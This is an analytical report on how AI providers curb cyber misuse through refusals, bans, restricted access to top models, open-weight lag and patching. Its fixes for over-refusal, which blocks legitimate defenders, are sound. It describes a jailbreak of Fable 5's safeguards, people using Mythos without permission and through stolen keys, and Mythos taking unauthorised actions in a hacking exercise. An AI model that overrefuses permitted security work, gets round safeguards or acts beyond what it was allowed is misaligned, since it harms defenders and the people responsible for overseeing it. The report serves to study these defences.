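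Anthropic expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and its current help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, warns that safeguards may block even approved users from work they are allowed to do.

Some of these errors are hard to avoid because attackers are rare among the people who ask about security. Suppose a provider receives a million security requests in a day, 1,000 of them from attackers, and its classifier blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the rest. It stops 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in ten blocked requests came from an attacker. Even if it wrongly blocked only 0.1% of legitimate requests, it would stop 999 of them, slightly more than the malicious ones. These assumptions are optimistic, since a classifier can't block 95% of attackers' requests and allow 99% of defenders' if the two groups send many of the same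 requests.

Blocks can also hinder defenders more than attackers. A defender who is blocked by mistake and follows the rules has to apply for an exemption and wait, while an attacker can lie or use another model. Talos saw one attacker abandon a model that refused a task and switch to a version without restrictions, which completed it. For this reason, Sergei, a malware analyst and editor at OALABS, argues against making models refuse more red-team work. He thinks an attacker could probably have done everything in the 14-company case with a less restricted model such as Kimi.

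His argument is persuasive for ambiguous requests but weaker for requests with no plausible defensive purpose, because refusing those hardly hinders defenders. ARTEX attackers preferred Chinese models without visible guardrails, which suggests that restrictions influence which models attackers choose. Whether switching makes them less effective depends on how far those models lag behind the restricted ones.

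### What a ban achieves

A ban works only after somebody notices the misuse. Anthropic's accounts of its cyber cases seldom give both the date misuse began and the date of the ban, so outsiders cannot calculate the usual delay, but the available details suggest it can last for weeks. One member of the extortion group that Anthropic links to ShinyHunters used a victim's stolen key to Anthropic's service to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. The same group once took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a three-week delay leaves time for many break-ins.

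In the two cases with preserved logs, outsiders discovered the attackers. The amateur had copied his Claude installation by 16 February 2026. The owner of a hijacked server caught him, and the OALABS researchers published their findings in June. Aur0ra's recorded sessions cover about six weeks, and the gang was discovered through its own exposed server. Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic did not answer questions from Reuters, so it isn't clear whether any of them had already noticed. If they had, they did not act in time to prevent the break-ins.

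The amateur's case also shows that an account can fail to identify the person using it. He had taken his copy of Claude from a Czech software developer whose server he broke into, and judging by the logs, both of them appear to have been using it. To Anthropic, the attacks would have appeared to come from a web developer. Monitoring over time ought to catch a sudden change from web design to break-ins, but banning the account would have punished the developer as well.

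Criminals now trade stolen access to AI. Anthropic lists three things that a criminal gains from a stolen AI key: something to sell, computing power at somebody else's expense, and cover, because the activity appears under the rightful owner's name. Brokers pass stolen keys to resellers, who replace each one when it stops working, so a ban only briefly interrupts their customers. Buyers also face risks. One group, GTG-50021, sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their credentials.

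Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through another account and says it uses what it learns from each case to detect the same people again. After banning the espionage group GTG-10007, it added monitoring for related activity. It doesn't publish how many banned users come back. Its report describes people who hid behind changing accounts and intermediaries to keep using Claude, and other blocked attackers switched to open-source models.

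The best argument for bans may be the information that the investigations behind them produce. An investigation can reveal victims who don't yet know about a break-in, and Anthropic notified some victims in the ShinyHunters cases. It also publishes technical traces and shares intelligence with governments and other companies. In turn, a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, and Anthropic removed the operation's account.

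Sharing information between AI companies matters because attackers often use more than one provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform and that some actors use several AI models at different stages of an operation. The amateur used both Claude and Codex. But attackers can easily replace a trace such as a network address, and there are no public figures on how often a shared trace has helped a second AI company find an attacker.

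Nearly all the evidence that bans work comes from the companies that impose them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, a total that includes scams and propaganda as well as hacking. The 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's study work out at a little over two a day. Both numbers would rise if the companies looked harder or if more people misused their models, so we can't tell from them which is happening. Providers have records that show how long each banned account had been attacking people before the ban and how many organisations it reached in that time, and publishing those figures would be more useful.

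## What does restricting access to the most capable models prevent?

Restricted access means offering a model, or its strongest cyber abilities, only to vetted users, so that most attackers never get access. Refusals and bans, by contrast, apply to people who can already use a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted restricted access in 2026, as their models became good enough at hacking to worry the companies.

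### How the companies restrict access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public and would start with chosen partners instead. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

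A week later Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. If a request to Fable 5 appears to involve hacking, classifiers stop it and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 runs without these cyber blocks. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered the switch. In its tests Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks, but those tests didn't include attempts to get around the safeguards. Participants in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so and found no "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic has kept the split in the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

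Vetting users is a middle option between the closed list and the blocked public version. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. OpenAI now runs the scheme under the name Daybreak. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members have to pass a government ID check and, since 1 September, sign in with a physical security key. Anthropic opened a three-tier version of its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October and is moving the Glasswing partners into the top tier.

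| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a reported flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
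| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Most defensive work, on general-purpose models with adjusted safeguards |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved defenders | Authorised vulnerability research and testing, on models trained for cybersecurity |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Anthropic forbids some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, in every tier. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access.

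GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, came out in September under all of these arrangements. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version reviews code for security problems but blocks the creation of exploits. OpenAI opened the advanced abilities to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue members to follow. It also trained the model itself to refuse more. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account monitoring still have to catch the rest, roughly one in twelve.

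Since August, Anthropic has also let companies on its Enterprise plan have Mythos scan their code and suggest fixes, but they can't write prompts for it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior needs direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. This seems right, and the arrangement is probably the least leaky one, since a thief who took over such an account would get a list of flaws in one company's software but no general hacking tool. The list would still be valuable to anyone who wanted to attack that company.

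### Why Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 for 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it three days later, after the US government applied export controls to it and another new model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and required the company to block foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

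The government had learned of a report from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. With it, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its account, Anthropic mentions no attack that used the technique.

Anthropic then repeated the work with weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned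 the next day.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension prevented very little, because an attacker could have got the same help from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. It also cost vetted defenders access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale, and it tested only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried about what else the technique could unlock. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this would be more persuasive if it came from the centre itself. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

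The episode added a restriction based on citizenship, which neither company had designed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Sobhan reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

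### Does the lack of known misuse mean that restriction works?

The best evidence for restricting access is that Anthropic, in its September misuse report, found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The only misuse it found of that class of models, in any field, was one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities.

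We would expect this record if restricting access worked. Thousands of people with bad intentions could buy Opus, while only about 200 organisations that Anthropic had chosen could use Mythos. Hacking requests made to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 instead, so attackers had little reason to pay Fable's prices.

Limited detection could also explain the clean record. Suppose five groups had misused Fable or Mythos by the end of August and Anthropic had a 20% chance of noticing each one. The probability that it noticed none would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. If its chance of noticing each were 50%, that probability would be about 3%. The clean record is therefore strong evidence for restriction only if Anthropic catches much of the misuse, and no outsider knows how much it catches. In the two cases where attackers' own logs survived, outsiders found the attackers. Anthropic probably has a better chance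 of noticing misuse of its top models, because since June it has required customers, with few exceptions, to let it keep 30 days of their Mythos-class traffic.

Fable 5 was also on sale for only about 65 days before the end of August, while attackers could use other Claude models for all nine months that the report covers. Some of Anthropic's investigations take weeks, so misuse that began in August might not have reached a September report. Some misuse of Fable may also be recorded under Opus. When Fable's classifiers catch a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic doesn't explain which model its records would list for the attacker.

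At least one group used Mythos without permission. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a small private group had been using Mythos Preview continuously since its release, partly thanks to a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* dates the first access to launch day. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had found no sign that its core systems were affected. The September report is consistent with that. But the closed list had failed to keep the group out on the first day, and the group still had access two weeks later, so the absence of harm seems to have depended on who got in.

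Evidence from outside Anthropic would help most. Researchers keep finding attackers' AI logs on badly secured servers, and these show which models criminals use. The logs from the amateur who broke into 14 companies and from the Aur0ra gang can't support conclusions about Fable, because the amateur used older models and Aur0ra's sessions ended before Fable's launch. If logs from 2027 show criminals using Opus but no successful attacks with Fable or Mythos, the case for restriction will be much stronger. Anthropic could also publish how many suspicious accounts it investigated on each model.

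Even perfect restriction prevents only the additional harm that the best model would do beyond the next best. GTG-20006 and the ShinyHunters affiliates stole from ministries and cloud companies using models that anyone could buy. The gap between restricted and generally available models also changes. On the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1 and 67.6% for Opus 5.5, tested without its safeguards. Opus 5.5 is on general sale, so in this case its safeguards, rather than restricted access, keep ordinary customers from Mythos-class hacking. Mythos 5.2 has since scored 76.3%.

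Restricting who can use a model also does little to stop the model from acting without instructions. Mythos 5 was open only to approved organisations in July, when it took nearly all the unauthorised actions in AISI's hacking exercise. Restriction may reduce the number of people who run such a model with its safeguards off, but the testers still run it that way.

### How attackers get access anyway

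Attackers who can't or won't open an account can use somebody else's. In 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident response company, handled several cases of LLMjacking, in which attackers break into an organisation's cloud environment and run AI models at its expense. Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges in some of these cases passed $100,000 in a day, and that the worst reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. One botnet used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours. A run through AISI's simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so $100,000 would pay for more than 1,100 attempts.

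Much of the stolen capacity goes on sale. Google calls the shops "LLM mixers" because they spread customers' requests over a pool of stolen credentials. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* describes offers on Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces, some of them for models with safeguards already disabled. Prices run from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Anthropic's launch price for Fable 5 was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the lowest price is about a hundredth of the official input price. Neither account of Google's findings names the models on offer, however, so they may not be comparable to Fable 5. At $0.10 per million, the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for one run would cost $10.

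Google's researchers said in September that this trade undermines one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, the cost of premium models and computing power, according to Help Net Security. In the same report, they described a server where an attacker was sorting more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services.

A stolen key normally gives the thief only the access its owner had. Criminals have used keys from ordinary companies to run Opus and Sonnet at other people's expense, but those keys give access only to the public models, with their safeguards on. To reach Mythos with its cyber blocks lifted, they would need a key or a login from an approved organisation. Vetting therefore makes those organisations more attractive targets, and AI companies have responded with security conditions. Anthropic requires approved customers to replace their access keys at least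 every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. One attacker in its September report used a victim's key for about three weeks. Under the seven-day rule that key would have expired within a week, although an intruder still inside the victim's systems could have taken the next one.

Each additional approved organisation is another place from which access can leak. If, to use an invented figure, each had a 1% chance a year of losing control of its access, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. This risk gives the companies a reason to keep the group small, which conflicts with the demands of those outside it.

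### Who is left out?

Anthropic said in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had given access to about 200, at most one in a thousand.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations that spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, while their smaller competitors had to wait. Axios points out that selective access lets both AI companies make money from a dangerous product while they consider going public. Anthropic published its launch partners, but OpenAI declined to name the first testers of Astra's advanced abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

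There is a good argument for giving large organizations access first. When the Linux Foundation or Apple fixes a flaw, the fix reaches everyone who installs the update, including a small clinic that has never heard of Glasswing. A few dozen partners can protect many people this way, with few places for the model to leak from. But these updates don't fix the clinic's badly configured server or remove its forgotten supplier account, and attackers use AI against neglected systems like these.

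Anthropic's October tiers partly addressed the complaint. An independent researcher can now apply for Defense Access with a passport and possibly a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Individuals still can't get Red Team Access, the tier for offensive work. A small testing firm without an established accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent client work, so a new firm or a one-person business can't qualify. Reviews for this tier should take two weeks but currently take longer because of demand. Independent researchers often need a working exploit to persuade a software company to take a report seriously. Defense Access covers "validation" of a vulnerability, but Anthropic lists exploit development only under Red Team Access.

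Defenders complain that the models refuse too much, whether or not they have been approved for access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August after many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Ordinary customers also complained when Astra came out in stages, and Sam Altman apologised to them, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

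Access for defenders outside the United States can also depend on the US government. When it relaxed its controls in June, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when Fable 5 returned worldwide. A European grid operator that wants Specialized Access must pass a review in which the US government takes part. OpenAI gave the British and American AI institutes an early cyber model to evaluate, but access for testing doesn't secure hospitals. An American official could fairly reply that a government has reason to care which foreign organisations hold a tool that finds zero-days in every major operating system.

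The benefit of restricting Mythos and the harm to small defenders without access both depend on how much the model adds to what Opus or a competitor's model can do, which is unknown. If it adds a lot, the restriction is worth having, but the people excluded have a serious complaint. Critics who call the restrictions pointless because other models are nearly as good can't also claim that exclusion does great harm, except perhaps to security companies, which can lose customers to a rival with a famous model whether or not it finds more flaws. The AI companies' behavior suggests that they think the difference is large. Anthropic, for example, has put $35 million in credits into securing open-source software, whose volunteer maintainers are among the defenders least able to pay for a model like Mythos.

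## Can defenders fix flaws before the same capability spreads?

Keeping a model such as Mythos from the public gives defenders time to fix flaws before another developer releases an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking. How much restricting access helps depends on how long the delay lasts and how much defenders repair in that time.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. It tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (Z.ai) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and compared each with the closed model that performed about as well. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates. AISI used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and its simulated networks, with ten runs per model.

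GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

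AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro also fits the range less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model at hacking when it came out. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

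The estimate is also based on past progress. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought one of the largest jumps AISI has seen. AISI doesn't predict that open models will match that jump as quickly. If they did, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would be due between August and November 2026, and an equivalent of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

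Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, gave an early indication. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
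|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited fully, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It completed 17 steps on average, close to the 16 AISI had recorded for Opus 4.6, a model from February. This is consistent with a lag of about five months. The gap in the table looks much wider because the leading models improved so much in those five months. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in.

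### Why a provider cannot supervise a downloaded model

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the developer has no account to ban and no traffic to screen with a classifier. Trained refusals are part of the model's files, so they remain after download, but anyone who has the files can change them. AISI found that refusals barely hindered its tests of the open models, and Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

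The provider of a closed model can also correct its mistakes. When the US government objected to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew the model and added a new classifier. Moonshot AI could not do the same for copies of Kimi K3 that other people had already downloaded. AISI calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Open models also help defenders, who can run them without sending confidential data to another company. Hugging Face used open models when it fought off OpenAI's agents in July. They are also cheap, which helps both defenders and attackers. AISI estimates that a full run of The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

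### Copying a stronger model's answers

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the lag because it takes much less time and computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers often do it with their own models, which Anthropic accepts as legitimate, but it objects to companies that covertly copy Claude through fake accounts and stolen keys.

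In its September misuse report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's written reasoning to train its Qwen models.

Anthropic had given a much lower figure in June, when it counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. Both figures could be right. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges took place in May and early June, the other 122 million would average about 2.2 million a day until the end of July, which is below the reported peak. But the link to Alibaba is based on Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

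Anthropic's much smaller case against Zhipu is more relevant to hacking. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu turned public vulnerability data into hacking puzzles and collected attempts to solve them by another American company's top model. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu had first tried Fable, an Anthropic model, but its cyber safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu moved to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. Classifiers meant to stop attackers therefore also hindered copying. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which is another reason to think that restricting access lengthens the lag.

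Sources disagree about how much hacking ability a distilled model inherits. Anthropic's experiments suggest that it can gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking, because general reasoning helps with every task. Anthropic adds that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. The Decoder sees signs in Kimi K3's results that there is a limit to what transfers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable, yet Kimi K3 does far better on general benchmarks than on exploits. Claude's classifiers may have kept exploit work out of the answers that Moonshot could collect.

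Both findings could be true if a copied model gains some exploit skill from general reasoning but needs examples for the hardest exploits. Neither shows how many months distillation cuts from the lag. The lag narrowed while these campaigns were growing, but Chinese developers were also improving their own methods.

The US government made similar accusations on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies said Chinese companies had been extracting abilities from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Alibaba and the other companies AP approached did not immediately respond.

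China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day to the advisory, not to Anthropic's figure of 151 million. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models. The ministry also accused Washington of double standards and of protecting a monopoly on computing power, and threatened countermeasures.

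The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic doesn't dispute that. They disagree about access without permission, and Xinhua's report of the reply doesn't mention the fake accounts. The legal question matters little to defenders, because a strong open model shortens the time they have to fix flaws whether or not its developer broke anyone's terms.

### What defenders have found and fixed

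Software makers have fixed far more flaws in 2026 than ever before. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) gives these figures for updates released around July:

| Software maker | Flaws fixed or disclosed | Comparable update in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1,449 | 309 |
| Microsoft | 642 | less than a quarter as many |
| Google (Chrome) | 433 | 11 |

Google's staff and tools reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws. Its director of engineering for Chrome credits better AI models and more investment. Google and Microsoft both had early, restricted access to Mythos Preview, but they also build their own AI security tools, so outsiders can't tell how many of these fixes came from that access.

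The number of flaws found but not yet fixed is harder to establish, because a company normally publishes a flaw only when it has a fix. Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities in early testing, and someone has to confirm each one, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Large companies can hire people to do this work, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source program may receive more reports than they can read.

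Public vulnerability counts also miss some successful repairs. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) explains that cloud providers routinely repair AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a public identification number. These may be the most complete repairs, since one change protects every customer without anyone having to install anything.

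### What attackers have exploited

The US government keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and The Business Times reported in July that it showed no increase in 2026. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said, "We just aren't seeing the numbers to back up the doom and gloom prophets."

Google's data are less comforting. Help Net Security reports that Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in those eight months, about four times the monthly rate. Google and the US government may use different criteria for including a flaw, and the government catalogue's figure predates August, the worst month for zero-days in Google's data.

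Attackers still used only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. The total number of disclosures doubled between January and August, but ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* notes that automatic numbering inflates it. Google counted about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel alone and saw attackers exploit none of them as zero-days. The number of high-risk disclosures is a better guide to the danger, and it rose even faster, from 131 in January to 350 in August.

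Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, which raised the year's monthly average. The previous seven months must have averaged between nine and ten, only slightly more than the eight a month in 2025. One bad month is weak evidence of a trend, and Google warns that a single burst of attacks or the timing of vendors' announcements can change the monthly count. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google also considers attacks on AI-discovered flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

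Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible explanations for the small rise in zero-days. Models may be good at exploiting known flaws but not yet at discovering important new ones in large numbers, or governments and brokers may be secretly collecting zero-days discovered by AI. He thinks the second is less likely because so many researchers are looking for zero-days with AI. The tests of GPT-6 Astra are evidence against the first explanation for the newest models, but few attackers had access to anything comparable before September.

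### Four days after the PaperCut fix

Attackers did not have to wait for an open model to catch up with Mythos before exploiting flaws that a vendor had already fixed. PaperCut, which makes the print-management software, published its advisory on 27 August. SC Media reports that attackers were already exploiting the two flaws by then, so this campaign was a second wave.

GreyNoise, which published a timeline of that second wave, describes hundreds of agents running a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex software. Early press accounts had called the use of AI probable. The attacker created an empty workspace on the afternoon of 31 August and downloaded the versions of PaperCut from before and after the fix. Just under four hours later the attacker was running code on a real server in Australia, and about two hours after that controlled the victim's whole network. The main campaign began the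 next morning. It broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* independently supports the account. Blackpoint's researchers recovered the attacker's working files, which included notes apparently kept for the agents about finished work, obstacles and what to try next.

The attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but by our count 20 of the 440 servers they hijacked were in those countries, including nine in South Africa. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents ignored the list.

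Nearly half of the servers (204) belonged to educational organisations. Some of the 12 victims that lost control of their whole network had never installed fixes for two Windows flaws from 2021.

### What a delay of four to seven months is worth

A rough calculation can show how many systems would still be open to attack when the delay ends. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws from the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of them after a fix came out, and that about 8% were still open after a year. If the unpatched share falls by a constant proportion each day between those two points, then after *t* days it is

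0.5 × 0.16^((*t* − 55) / 310)

The period for defenders starts when a vendor releases a fix, but the period for attackers starts earlier, when the restricted model appears. The last column of the table therefore assumes that finding and fixing the flaw takes the first 60 days after the model appears.

| Time until an open model catches up | Still unpatched, fix ready on day 1 | Still unpatched, fix ready on day 60 |
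|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 34% | 48% |
| 7 months | 20% | 28% |
| 10 months | 11% | 16% |

If the fix takes 60 days to arrive, a four-month lag would leave nearly half of the systems exposed, and a seven-month lag would leave more than a quarter exposed. Those three extra months would protect about 200 systems in every 1,000, so lengthening the lag is worthwhile even though many systems would remain exposed. Releasing the fix sooner helps about as much. With a four-month lag, a fix available on the first day would protect about 140 more systems in every 1,000 than one available on day 60.

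The real figures could be better or worse. Verizon's data cover flaws already under attack, which organisations should treat as urgent. The data also predate the rush of fixes in 2026, and an IT department with twice as many updates to install may take longer over each. But Chrome mostly updates itself, so it would do much better than the table suggests.

The calculation also assumes that attackers do nothing until an open model catches up. That is reasonable for a flaw that only the defenders know about, but once there was a fix to study, the PaperCut attackers needed four days and an ordinary open model. Four days after a fix is released, far fewer than half of all systems have installed it. A programme that uses early access to find and fix thousands of flaws therefore creates a dangerous period after each release.

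Defenders still have reason to fix flaws. Somebody else may already know about them, as with PaperCut, and if defenders left the rest alone, no fix would exist when a model that matches Mythos eventually found them. But the months of delay mainly protect people who install updates promptly. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told The Business Times that attackers took an average of 24 hours to exploit a vulnerability in 2026, down from 72 hours in 2025.

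### Does AI favour defenders in the long run?

Many people in the industry expect defenders to come out ahead eventually. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects developers to build AI checks into software development, which would make code harder to exploit than ever. He runs Google Cloud's security business and so has a commercial interest, but he also warns of a "critical window of risk" before that happens.

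Developers can scan their code before attackers see it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and one scan with a good model finds 90% of them. If the developer scans once before release, 10 flaws remain, and an attacker with the same model could find up to nine of them if the two scans miss different flaws. If each scan's misses are independent, three scans by the developer leave an average of 0.1 flaws. If every scan misses the same 10 flaws, further scans with that model help neither the developer nor the attacker. An attacker would therefore need a better model to find flaws that a thorough developer missed, which is why it matters that defenders get the best models first.

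The argument depends on developers scanning their code and users installing the fixes. It is weakest for systems that nobody updates, such as computers still missing the 2021 Windows fixes or devices their manufacturer no longer supports. Their flaws remain while the models available to attackers improve, so AI makes these systems steadily less safe. Better code in new products helps the owners of these systems only if they replace them.

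New software, including software for running AI, also brings new flaws. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities in AI-related products disclosed in 2026, half of them in frameworks that coordinate agents. Attackers are known to have used only a handful so far.

A fix installed after a break-in may not remove the intruder. For this reason, after attackers exploited flaws in Citrix's NetScaler network equipment in September, Charles Carmakal of Google's Mandiant advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before installing the fix.

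Google's researchers recommend that organisations start with the flaws that attackers are using instead of trying to install every update at once. Only about one in 431 flaws is exploited, so this greatly reduces the urgent work, but it depends on somebody noticing the first attacks and doesn't protect the first victims. Owners of equipment that they can't update have to keep attackers away from it, which sometimes works even against fast agents. The PaperCut attacker, for example, failed against a server behind a filter run by the internet company Cloudflare.

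## What stops an AI system from attacking on its own?

Most measures against misuse restrict customers, which does little when no customer intends harm. Usage policies apply to people, but the people running OpenAI's tests had no plan to attack Hugging Face. Vetting checks who a customer is, but the testers whose runs went wrong in 2026 were AI companies, a contracted security firm and a government institute, all of which would pass vetting. Banning an account doesn't help when it belongs to the developer.

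Classifiers are the exception, because they can block hacking whether a person or the AI system started it. In the main cases, however, the testers had switched the classifiers off to measure the models' full ability.

### Which safeguards were on?

| Incident | Off or missing | In place | What ended it |
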